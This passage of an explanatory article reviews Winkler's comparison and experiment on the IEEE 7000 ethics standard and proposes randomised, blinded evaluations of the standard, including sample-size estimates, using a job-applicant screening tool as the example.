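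The comparison also exposed weak points in IEEE 7000. Managers have to approve what a project shares with stakeholders, so they could censor it. Winkler thinks the Value Lead has too much power, because they help identify and rank the values, negotiate compromises and document the result. A company could reduce both risks by giving someone outside the project access to the full record.

A comparison on paper can show that a framework includes a step, but not that the step works. Winkler's criteria also favoured both frameworks from the start. The criteria come from mediation theory, a philosophical account of how technology shapes what people do. Winkler believes both frameworks already apply this theory, partly without their developers realising it.

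### Winkler's experiment

Winkler then tried to measure quality by judging the requirements people write for a product, without building it. In 2020, 293 participants, most of them students, imagined that only one navigation app was on the market and listed what its developers should never forget. Each participant first read a randomly chosen definition of either goals, needs, user requirements, "human values" as in value sensitive design, or "material values" as in IEEE 7000. They spent about five minutes on the task.

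Two coders turned the answers into 89 system requirements without knowing which definition each participant had read. Another 162 people, again mostly students, rated samples of these requirements for technical maturity and for their likely effect on individual, social, economic, environmental and technical sustainability. Winkler used the sustainability ratings to measure "ethical potential".

The table shows the main significant differences. A functional requirement states what the app does, such as showing the arrival time, and a non-functional one states how well the app should do it.

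| Measure | Group that read about values | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements per person | 2.23 (material values) | 3.63 (user requirements) |
| Originality of non-functional requirements, from 0 to 1 | 0.96 (human values) | 0.95 (user requirements) |
| Technical maturity of non-functional requirements, out of 7 | 5.91 (material values) | 5.76 (goals) |
| Economic sustainability of non-functional requirements, out of 7 | 5.61 (human values) | 5.75 (user requirements) |

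Reading about values made no significant difference to the other four kinds of sustainability. The small economic difference, which went against human values, may be due to chance. Five kinds of sustainability and two kinds of requirement make ten tests, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The thesis also gives identical test statistics for economic sustainability and technical maturity, so one of them may be a copying error.

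Winkler calls the results "inconclusive" and takes them as a sign that a company can't just replace the word "goals" with "values" and expect more ethical software. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about IEEE 7000 as a whole. Participants read a definition but did not answer the three ethical questions, meet stakeholders or rank anything. The full method might do much better or might also make no difference.

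The approach is still useful because judging requirements takes far less work than judging finished products. A researcher could repeat the experiment with teams that carry out the whole process, and use people the system affects as raters.

### An evaluation that would settle more

A better evaluation would pair teams with similar experience and give both the same brief, such as building a tool that shortlists job applicants. The team that uses IEEE 7000 would be chosen by coin toss. If teams chose for themselves, the most motivated would probably pick the standard, and their motivation might explain any improvement.

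The team working without the standard should get the same number of hours, a budget for talking to applicants, and an instruction to ask what could go wrong. Otherwise the evaluation might only show that teams do better work when they have more time. A company deciding whether to adopt the standard might also want a comparison with its usual practice, since ordinary teams rarely get those extra hours. The evaluation would then need a third group.

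The evaluators should decide which outcomes to measure before the teams start. For a hiring tool, these could include the share of qualified applicants it rejects, the gap in that share between groups, and the share of applicants who understand how the software uses their data. Applicants and recruiters should help choose the outcomes. The list should not include the number of values a team identifies. The teams should not see the list, because they would design for it.

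People affected by such tools, including some rejected job applicants, should then try the finished products without knowing which teams used the standard, and judge whether the process was respectful and the explanations clear. Because they can't tell whether the software ranked them correctly, experienced recruiters would have to judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores.

Follow-up should last at least a year after release, because customers change their settings and developers change the software. Evaluators also need to count the products that teams abandon. IEEE 7000 allows a team to stop a project for ethical reasons, and an evaluation of released products alone would miss what may be one of the standard's main benefits.

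Finally, each team should record its hours, its payments to stakeholders and any delay. If following the standard takes 900 extra hours and gets 60 more qualified applicants onto shortlists each year, that is 15 hours per additional applicant in the first year. Managers can then decide whether the improvement is worth the time.

The main obstacle is finding enough teams. Suppose the gap between groups varies from product to product with a standard deviation of 6 points, and IEEE 7000 reduces the gap by 3 points. An evaluation would need about 64 teams that follow the standard and 64 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the teams were paired and results within pairs had a correlation of 0.5, about 34 pairs would be enough. With only 10 unpaired teams on each side, the evaluation could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points or more. Adding more applicants would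 not solve this, because the standard is applied by team.

No single company could run such a trial, but a research funder or a regulator could. Coding agents have made it much cheaper to build the same product many times since Winkler wrote, although interviews and follow-up still take people's time. A funder could have every team build a working prototype, then pay for only a few pairs to continue through to release.

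### A version for one company

The screening company can learn a lot with only one team. Before the first value workshop, the team spends a day writing down what it would build under its usual process, then dates the document and gives it to someone outside the project. This plan is only for comparison. The person who keeps it should check it against the last release, in case the team deliberately made the plan poor.

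Two colleagues then interview five applicants, without using any particular method, and write a second plan that includes what they learned. After that, the team carries out the IEEE 7000 process and writes a third.

The company picks the three most important differences between the plans and decides in advance what would count as an improvement. If the team has dropped the career-gap filter, the company can run the software with and without the filter on the same past applications, and have recruiters judge those applications without seeing the software's results. This test doesn't affect any live applicants. If the team has rewritten the description of how the video interview uses data, the company can show each version to a random half of a group of volunteers. It would need about 200 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share who understand the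 description. Six months after release, the company should repeat the measurements on live data.

This comparison is weaker than a trial with many teams. The team would probably have improved its first plan over the following months anyway, so the company may give the standard too much credit. The result also applies to only one product.

The second plan partly makes up for this, because it separates what the interviews achieved from what the full process added. Suppose the interviews took 30 hours and led the team to drop the filter, which put 40 more qualified women on shortlists. The IEEE 7000 process then took 600 hours and led to two more changes, neither with a measurable effect. The company should check whether those changes prevent a rare but serious harm that its test was too small to detect. If they don't, it can keep the interviews and use a much lighter process for its next product.
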